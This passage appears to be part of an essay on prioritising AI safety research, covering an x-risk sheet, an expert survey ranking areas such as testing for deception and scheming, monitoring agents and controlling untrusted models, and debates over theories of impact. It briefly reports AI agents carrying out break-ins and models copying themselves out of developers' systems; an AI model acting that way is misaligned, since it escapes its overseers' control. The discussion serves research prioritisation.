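Christiano suspected that most of Critch's unusual ratings came from unusual estimates of how large the different risks are. That seems right, since by the time he replied to Christiano, Critch thought an existential catastrophe was most likely to come from problems other than disobedient individual systems. Anyone who thinks scheming is the main danger would have to redo the helpfulness column, because the scores don't show how much each one depends on Critch's view.

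### The x-risk sheet

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes an existential risk (x-risk) sheet that researchers fill in about their own paper. The sheet produces no score, but its questions are the same for every paper, so readers can compare the answers.

The first part covers direct and diffuse effects. A direct effect reduces a particular danger, for example by making a model less deceptive. A diffuse effect changes the conditions that make accidents more or less likely, such as the cost of safety features, the resources of safety teams, an organisation's attitude to safety or the pressure of competition. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed this idea from the study of accidents in complex industries, where many factors contribute to a failure and affect each other. They think requiring every paper to link directly to a specific failure would exclude much useful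 work. This criticism applies to any theory of impact that allows only a single chain of causes.

The second part covers capability externalities, or whether the work improves safety more than general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both. For instance, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at noticing unusual inputs, so a method that raises both scores may leave a model no safer than ordinary progress would have. Some methods improve this detection with hardly any gain in accuracy, and these more clearly help safety.

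A reader could answer the main questions like this for Ouyang and colleagues' paper on InstructGPT:

| Question | Answer for the InstructGPT paper |
|---|---|
| Which dangers does the work reduce directly? | Models that ignore what people want or make things up |
| Which contributing factors does it improve? | The cost of safety, because RLHF adds little to the expense of training |
| In what future situation would it help? | Developers of a dangerous system already know how to train on human judgements and only need to improve the judges |
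| Does it depend heavily on human reliability? | Yes, because the training signal comes from human judgements |
| How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | Hard to show, because the largest gain was in helpfulness |
| How could it bring dangers closer? | By making language models commercially attractive and drawing in investment |

The answers to the last two questions count against the paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika also criticise this kind of work in general. They argue that users prefer smarter models, so training on preferences over a wide range of tasks can amount to making a model more intelligent. They suggest training on lasting human values instead, such as knowledge and friendship.

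Christiano could fill in the same sheet and reach a different conclusion, because he thinks somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. The two sides would differ mainly on the last two rows, so the sheet shows where they disagree. Its weakness is that researchers fill it in about their own work, and they have an interest in finding a large effect on safety and a small one on capabilities. Measuring both effects, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, would make biased answers harder to give, but nobody can measure a paper's effect on investment before publishing it.

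### The expert survey

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to judge 105 areas of research on the reliability and security of AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the 43 who described themselves, about half worked in universities, 84 percent specialised in computer science or machine learning, and only one worked mainly for a government.

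The respondents chose fields they knew and rated about ten areas each on average. For each area, they said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's core problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

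O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question. The table shows the top four, the bottom two and some areas in between that match agendas discussed earlier.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
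| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 15 | Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| 22 | Model organisms | 4.07 | 3.86 | 15.70 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 |
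| 47 | Iterated amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.89 |
| 60 | Finding features and circuits | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 |
| 75 | How training algorithms influence what a network learns | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training reduces a network's errors | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Practical testing and monitoring scored well, while general theory of deep learning scored poorly. Every area in the group on interactions between AI agents ranked in the top 30, which fits Critch's worry about many systems acting at once. But no area in accountability or fairness received enough ratings to be ranked, though Critch gave accountability an 8 for helpfulness.

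The exact ranks mean little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, it would have dropped to sixth. Different people also rated different areas, so a high rank may partly reflect generous raters. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people had favoured their own research.

### How far the experts disagreed

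O'Brien and colleagues published the variance of some ratings, which is roughly the average squared distance from the mean. On a five-point scale, the variance is close to 4 when half the people answer 1 and half answer 5. Experts agreed most about finding hidden abilities in models, including abilities that a model conceals during tests. Ratings of this area from 16 people had a variance of 0.38 for importance and 0.20 for tractability. Experts disagreed most about building systems whose safety can be proved mathematically, which 12 people rated with a variance of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability.

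The research on features and circuits came second for disagreement. Seven people rated its importance, with an average of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Those figures are only possible if none of the seven chose the neutral answer. For example, five may have answered 4 or 5 and two may have answered 1. The average therefore reflects a split among the raters rather than lukewarm support. Segerie and his critics disagreed about much the same research, and a funder would learn more from their arguments than from the average.

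### Adding and multiplying

Multiplication rewards areas that do fairly well on both questions over those that do very well on one. Two neighbouring areas in the ranking show the effect:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better ways to learn what people want | 3.60 | 3.67 | 13.20 | 7.27 |
| Restricting access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 7.50 |

The first area ranks 43rd and the second 44th. If O'Brien and colleagues had added the scores, the second would have ranked joint 36th, ahead of the first.

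The reason is that for any two scores x and y,

xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)².

The product of two scores equals the square of their average minus the square of half the gap between them. The access area has the higher average, 3.75, and its square is 14.06. Its two scores are 2 points apart, which lowers the product by 1 to 13.06. The gap between the other area's scores barely lowers its product.

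Multiplying the scores makes sense if an area must be both important and tractable, because an important problem that nobody can make progress on is a poor use of money. But multiplication requires a scale with a meaningful zero, and answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" do not have one. If O'Brien and colleagues had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4, the access area would have dropped from 44th to 48th. These choices hardly affect the order of the top five areas, because they did well on both questions.

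The scale also hides how large the differences between areas are. The top area's score is about 4.6 times the bottom area's, and no area could score more than 25 times another. When people multiply probabilities instead, as in the estimates for AI control, one project can easily come out a hundred times as valuable as another. A funder can use the survey to decide which areas to look at first, but not how much more to spend on one than on another.

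### What a single score hides

Suppose two projects each have a 9 percent chance of making a difference. The first has a 90 percent chance of producing a working technique, which companies have a 10 percent chance of adopting. The second has a 10 percent chance of producing a working technique, which companies have a 90 percent chance of adopting. Both would get the same score, but to improve its odds, the first project needs a regulator or a cheaper product, while the second needs better researchers.

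The survey would not rate them equally. Experts must assume when rating importance that somebody puts the solution into practice, so the first project's poor chance of adoption hardly affects its score, while the second project's poor chance of success lowers its tractability score. Neither question covers whether other people would do the work anyway. One respondent warned that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, might advance capabilities enough to offset its benefits for safety. The promise score has no place for that objection, though the x-risk sheet does.

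Hendrycks and Mazeika also write risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but they use the multiplication sign only to show that the factors interact. They keep the factors separate because each one can be reduced in a different way. A chemical company can use safer chemicals, build its plant far from towns or give its workers protective clothing, and it could not choose among these from a single figure for the total risk.

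It is unclear whether anyone still uses any of the three instruments in 2026. Critch's marks and the survey each reflect opinion at a single point in time. O'Brien and colleagues hoped to develop a continuously updated version, and they acknowledged that reasoning models had raised new problems since the survey closed. The incidents of 2026 have made its answers look more dated. Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems ranked only 58th, with a tractability of 2.75, because experts doubted that $10 million would achieve much. OpenAI later put new security measures in place within weeks of its agents' break-ins, although outside reviewers soon found more flaws. The low score may have been right for a small funder, but it was a poor guide to what a company with billions of dollars could do.

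## Whether researchers should have to state a theory of impact

A funder can only score a research area if somebody can say beforehand what the research would be good for. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, doubts that anybody can do this for the most important research. He made this argument in 2023 and again in 2025, both times against people who had used theories of impact to judge interpretability.

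### Electricity, astronomy and neural networks

Ngo first objected to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's critique of interpretability, calling it the wrong type of reasoning about new science. He wrote that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and asked readers to imagine Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical use.

After Galileo discovered the moons of Jupiter in 1610, he did propose that sailors could use them as a clock to work out their longitude, and mapmakers later used them this way on land. But he thought of the clock only after he had found the moons, so the example still supports Ngo's argument.

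Ngo thought interpretability was the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was reason enough to do it. He also thought alignment researchers backchain too much and forward-chain too little, while most machine-learning researchers do the opposite.

One reader objected that understanding neural networks would be wonderful, but current interpretability research was not producing the kind of understanding that would help safety soon. Ngo replied that much of Segerie's post amounted to not seeing how something could work, which nobody sees until somebody invents the technique. The reader answered that supporters had been making similar claims for more than seven years, with too few successes to justify the effort. This is a weakness in Ngo's argument, because supporters of a field that will never have a breakthrough can appeal to benefits nobody can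 foresee, just as supporters of a field on the verge of one can.

Other commenters asked whether understanding needs any justification. One thought it obvious that knowing how black-box systems work helps. Another answered that this knowledge could speed up capabilities more than safety, so a theory of impact should explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. A commenter on Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's post accepted Ngo's goal but thought researchers should pursue it directly, since academics already had candidate theories of deep learning, such as the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn. If it explained 80 percent of a model's behaviour, interpretability researchers could study why it failed on the other 20 percent.

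Rohin Shah was closer to Ngo and also avoided working backwards from possible uses. He looked for projects that extended what the tools could do. He had lost some enthusiasm for working out by hand how a model performs yet another simple task, because such projects reused the same well-tested techniques. He also liked to apply interpretability to practical problems, even when another method might do better, because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at the task.

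Charbel-Raphaël Segerie later moved some way towards Ngo's view. In a review of his own post, he wrote that he should have been more charitable about the indirect benefits of understanding models. He had also become more sympathetic to exploratory work that might reveal unknown possibilities.

### A generation that aims too low

In December 2025, Ngo replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's team explained how it chooses work by its expected effect on AGI. He was sceptical of choosing research by its theory of change, by comparative advantage, or by whether it will pay off within ten years. He thought this steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them, and that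 if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years, they would also have worked with a sense of scarcity and tension.

He then criticised a "generation" of safety researchers more broadly for settling for marginal gains. His examples included evaluations, scenarios of how AI might develop, Evan Hubinger's models of misalignment, frightening demonstrations, safety cases and a Californian AI safety bill. He wrote that most of the field was optimising for persuasive memos to politicians. He thought the older researchers at MIRI, and Paul Christiano, had at least known what real progress in understanding intelligence would feel like. Many of them had since given up, but he feared that newcomers would do so without ever knowing what they were giving up on.

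Shah pressed him on this, and Ngo conceded that "marginalist" had been a poor choice of word because it covered two different complaints. He now distinguished three kinds of work:

- Work whose effect would be mainly political. Everything on his list of examples belonged here.
- Engineering that tries to make models more aligned, such as monitoring a model's chain of thought.
- Science that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. If it succeeded, people would know in advance that a system was safe.

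He wanted more of the science. He thought ambitious interpretability had aimed at it, whereas pragmatic interpretability aimed at engineering and might drift into politics. For example, a method that stops models from behaving differently in tests could help fix a model, or it could end up being used to get better evidence to convince politicians and company leaders.

Daniel Kokotajlo was surprised to find his scenarios on the list. He saw his work as forecasting combined with ambitious plans to solve nearly all the problems. Ngo answered that political work counts as ambitious only if it tries to change the system itself, which few people attempt.

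### Most progress is marginal

Shah's main reply was that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from the approaches Ngo had dismissed, so anyone who thinks those approaches could be enough should lean towards them. Shah thought that control, chain-of-thought monitoring and amplified oversight could each prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand.

Shah was also surprised that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50 percent. He argued that many things should improve the odds in a complex situation that could go either way. Halving the odds of failure cuts a 40 percent risk to 25 percent, but barely changes a 99 percent one. Ngo's relative optimism therefore seemed to make engineering more attractive. Someone could avoid this conclusion by believing, for example, that the world has a 70 percent chance of being almost certainly safe and a 30 percent chance of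 being almost certainly doomed, so that small improvements hardly matter in either case. Shah thought few people really believed this.

Ngo answered that he often could not tell whether such work helps or harms. He regarded only agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability as robustly good, and was unsure about RLHF, evaluations and nearly all governance work. Shah replied that almost any action might backfire, but that this work still reduces risk substantially on average. The dispute over RLHF is unsettled, which gives Ngo's view some support.

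### Curiosity also built AI

Another commenter agreed that curiosity drives important discoveries and saw this as a reason for caution. He thought curiosity had been the main force behind the AI progress that safety researchers now fear, and that commercial motives had taken over only in recent years. He hesitated to encourage even safety researchers to follow their interests, because some dangers are hard to recognise and a curious person can make them worse without noticing. He suspected that his own early interest in cryptocurrency had done more harm than good.

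Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking. He thought deep learning grew when the field put that question aside and pursued results that were easier to measure, so he blamed metrics. He admitted that such explanations are easy to find in hindsight. He suggested checking whether researchers once avoided deep learning because it gave little insight into how minds work, but he had not done this himself.

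Even if he is right about the motives, his reply is only a partial defence. People who build powerful systems can use a discovery about intelligence whatever the discoverer's motives were. Researchers who had to include capability externalities in a theory of impact would at least think about this before publishing. The commenter wanted careful reasoning about consequences because he thought the world now changes too fast for people to rely on good habits and learn from their mistakes. Ngo pointed out that the same commenter considered humans very bad at such reasoning, which is a reason to look for strategies that need less of it.

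### Short timelines

Newton's mechanics could go a century before being put to use, but safety research is too late if it comes after the dangerous system. This is partly why the DeepMind team favours work that will be useful soon, since it thinks futures in which AGI arrives within a few years are the most important to influence.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should test their work against reality often even if AGI were 20 years away, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps and research with feedback moves faster. It compares basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark". It recommends regular checks on undirected work because a researcher can spend months on a hard idea without learning whether it is any good. It would allow more time between checks in areas such as designing new architectures, where experiments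 take longer.

One reader concluded instead that short timelines mean people should work to make them longer. Another thought that safety researchers dismiss a pause in AI development too quickly, since large political changes often look impossible until they happen. Policy partly determines how much time there is, but an individual researcher cannot count on getting more. Even OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 ended within weeks.

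### Several theories at once

Neel Nanda takes a middle position, advising researchers to keep several theories of impact in mind without depending on any one. The DeepMind team follows this advice in its exploratory projects by starting in settings that look useful under several theories. This leaves room for surprises but rules out settings that look useful under none.

Routes to impact often depend on the same condition, which limits how much an agenda gains from having more of them. Suppose an agenda has ten routes, each with a 5 percent chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 40 percent. But if all ten work only when researchers learn to interpret large models in detail, and that has a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one works is at most 10 percent, however many routes with the same condition are added.

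A long list of theories of impact can therefore make an agenda look safer than it is. Someone who follows Nanda's advice should look for routes to impact that could still work if the others failed. For example, a method for reading a model's internal signals might work as a low-overhead monitor even if nobody ever fully explains a model. Producing evidence that persuades a regulator requires another kind of success. Routes like these spread the risk much better than ten uses that all depend on the same complete explanation.

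### Counting where useful research came from

Most of the historical argument rests on hand-picked cases. When the organisers of an interpretability workshop asked David Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, for his opinion of the DeepMind post, he told the story of Venetian glassmaking. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the changes on the glassmaking island of Murano in the 17th century with those in interpretability now. Such stories show that curiosity can lead to useful results, but not how often it does. In the 1960s and 1970s, three groups of American researchers tried to find out by counting.

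The Defense Department's Project Hindsight studied 20 weapon systems, including the Minuteman missile and the C-141 transport aircraft. Teams of scientists and engineers identified the advances that made each system better than its predecessor, then traced who had made them and why. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported the results in *Science* in 1967. Of 710 advances, 91 percent were in technology and 9 percent in science. Nearly 95 percent came from people working on a recognised defence need, and only 0.3 percent, about two advances, came from undirected science.

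The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, then commissioned a study called *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), or TRACES. Researchers at the IIT Research Institute in Chicago chose five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope. They identified about 340 key events and attributed 70 percent of them to research with no practical mission, 20 percent to research with a mission, and 10 percent to development.

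For a 1976 study in *Science*, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps asked doctors to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating the heart, blood vessels and lungs, such as open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With about 140 consultants, they then selected 529 articles that had been essential to these advances. In 217 of them, or 41 percent, the scientists had no clinical purpose at the time.

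| Study | Starting point | What the researchers counted | How far back they looked | Share from undirected research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 weapon systems | 710 advances | About 20 years | 0.3% |
| TRACES | 5 innovations | About 340 key events | 50 years or more | 70% |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 medical advances | 529 key articles | Into the 19th century | 41% |

Much of the gap between the first two rows probably comes from how far back the researchers looked. In TRACES, research without a mission was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and about 90 percent of it was complete ten years before the innovation. A study covering only the previous 20 years would have missed much of it. Sherwin and Isenson noted that the weapons also depended on older theories they had not counted, such as thermodynamics and quantum mechanics.

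The choice of cases also mattered, because an improved missile mostly needs better versions of known parts, whereas the video recorder was a new kind of product. The groups also defined basic research differently. Comroe and Dripps classed about 62 percent of their articles as basic research, meaning research into how the body or a drug works. Only 41 percent of the articles had no clinical purpose, so at least a fifth described basic research that did have one. The kind of science Ngo prefers could therefore also start from a practical problem.

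The judgements were also subjective, and the results suited the sponsors. The Defense Department's study found that its own directed research had been useful, and the Science Foundation's found the same about basic research. In 2003 a British team tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's work and concluded that their method was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

All three groups also started from successes, so none of them counted the research that led nowhere. Suppose that 1,000 undirected projects produce 70 key events and 100 directed projects produce 20. Undirected research would account for more than three quarters of the events, even though a directed project would be almost three times as likely to produce one. A funder deciding where to put the next dollar needs the success rates, which these studies cannot provide.

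The delay in TRACES is the most useful finding for the argument about AI, and both sides can use it. It supports Ngo's claim that a ten-year limit would exclude much of the research behind major innovations. But if dangerous AI is likely to arrive within ten years, most undirected work that starts now will come too late. Suppose a project takes 25 years to become useful and there is a 20 percent chance that dangerous AI takes longer than that to arrive. To have the same expected value as a project that is ready whenever AI comes, it must be five times as valuable if it is ready in time. Delays may be much shorter in a field where people can run an experiment in an afternoon and AI does some of the work, but nobody has measured them for alignment.

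### Unreliable accounts

Ngo's argument first casts doubt on the accuracy of theories of impact. If nobody can foresee how a discovery will be useful, a detailed chain of steps from a new theory of deep learning to a safer world is mostly guesswork, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps makes the guess look more precise than it is. Funders should not use the resulting figures to rank fundamental research.

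The problem is smaller for research with a definite product. The builders of a monitor for AI agents know who would use it and roughly what it would cost, so they can reasonably describe how it would be adopted and what threat it addresses. Unreliable accounts can also be useful if people go back to them. Christiano had a definite expectation of when debate would start working on language models, so he could later see that he was wrong. A researcher who only felt that the work was promising might not have noticed the error.

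It is still worth asking whether any piece of research could do harm. A physicist who cannot predict the uses of a discovery can still ask who could use it first. Ngo has a short theory of impact himself, that understanding what goes on inside neural networks lets developers make them safe by design. His objection therefore applies more to long, detailed theories of impact than to having one at all.

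### Selecting the wrong work

Requiring researchers to state a theory of impact can do harm even if every account is accurate, because a demand for convincing stories favours work whose benefits are easy to describe. Dafoe noticed this with grants. A commenter on the DeepMind post quoted the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, who compared effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful estimation, to a metal detector that is very good at finding some metals but misses others. Collison doubted that anyone using the movement's methods would have funded David Hume to write *A Treatise of Human Nature*. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a similar worry about proxy tasks.

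Better forecasting would not cure this bias, but a funder can limit it by not applying the same test to every project. It could reserve part of its budget for people with a record of surprising and correct results, without asking them to explain the benefits of their work. Another commenter on the DeepMind post suggested exempting individual projects from needing a proxy task if the researchers explained why one was hard to find and why the work was worth continuing anyway. The commenter admitted that this would be a higher bar and that the reasoning would be harder for others to check.

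Without the requirement, other influences would still shape what researchers work on. A long-time sceptic of mechanistic interpretability blamed its dominance on a culture that worships geniuses, though many readers disagreed. Newcomers who have no theory of impact must still choose a topic, and they may follow famous researchers or whatever their training programme teaches. Asking them for a rough theory, and having a mentor argue with it, is useful even if no funder sees the result.

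### Discouraging ambition

Ngo's complaint about small aims applies to some uses of theories of impact much more than others. He quoted Buck Shlegeris, who says he mostly thinks about measures that AI companies could take on a low budget, and about how to raise that budget a little. Someone who starts from those limits will hardly ever propose a new science of intelligence. The ten-year limit has a similar effect.

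But the older researchers whom Ngo admires worked backward from the whole problem. Christiano's worst-case method and Soares's test both demand far more than a marginal improvement. Researchers can therefore become more ambitious by naming the catastrophe and saying what a complete solution would have to achieve.

The habit of counting only the gains that today's budgets and deadlines allow discourages ambition. A team can work within those limits and still write down what it has left out because of them. The DeepMind team did this when it said that, in a strictly technical sense, it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering. A newcomer who reads that at least knows what the larger goal was and can decide to work on it.
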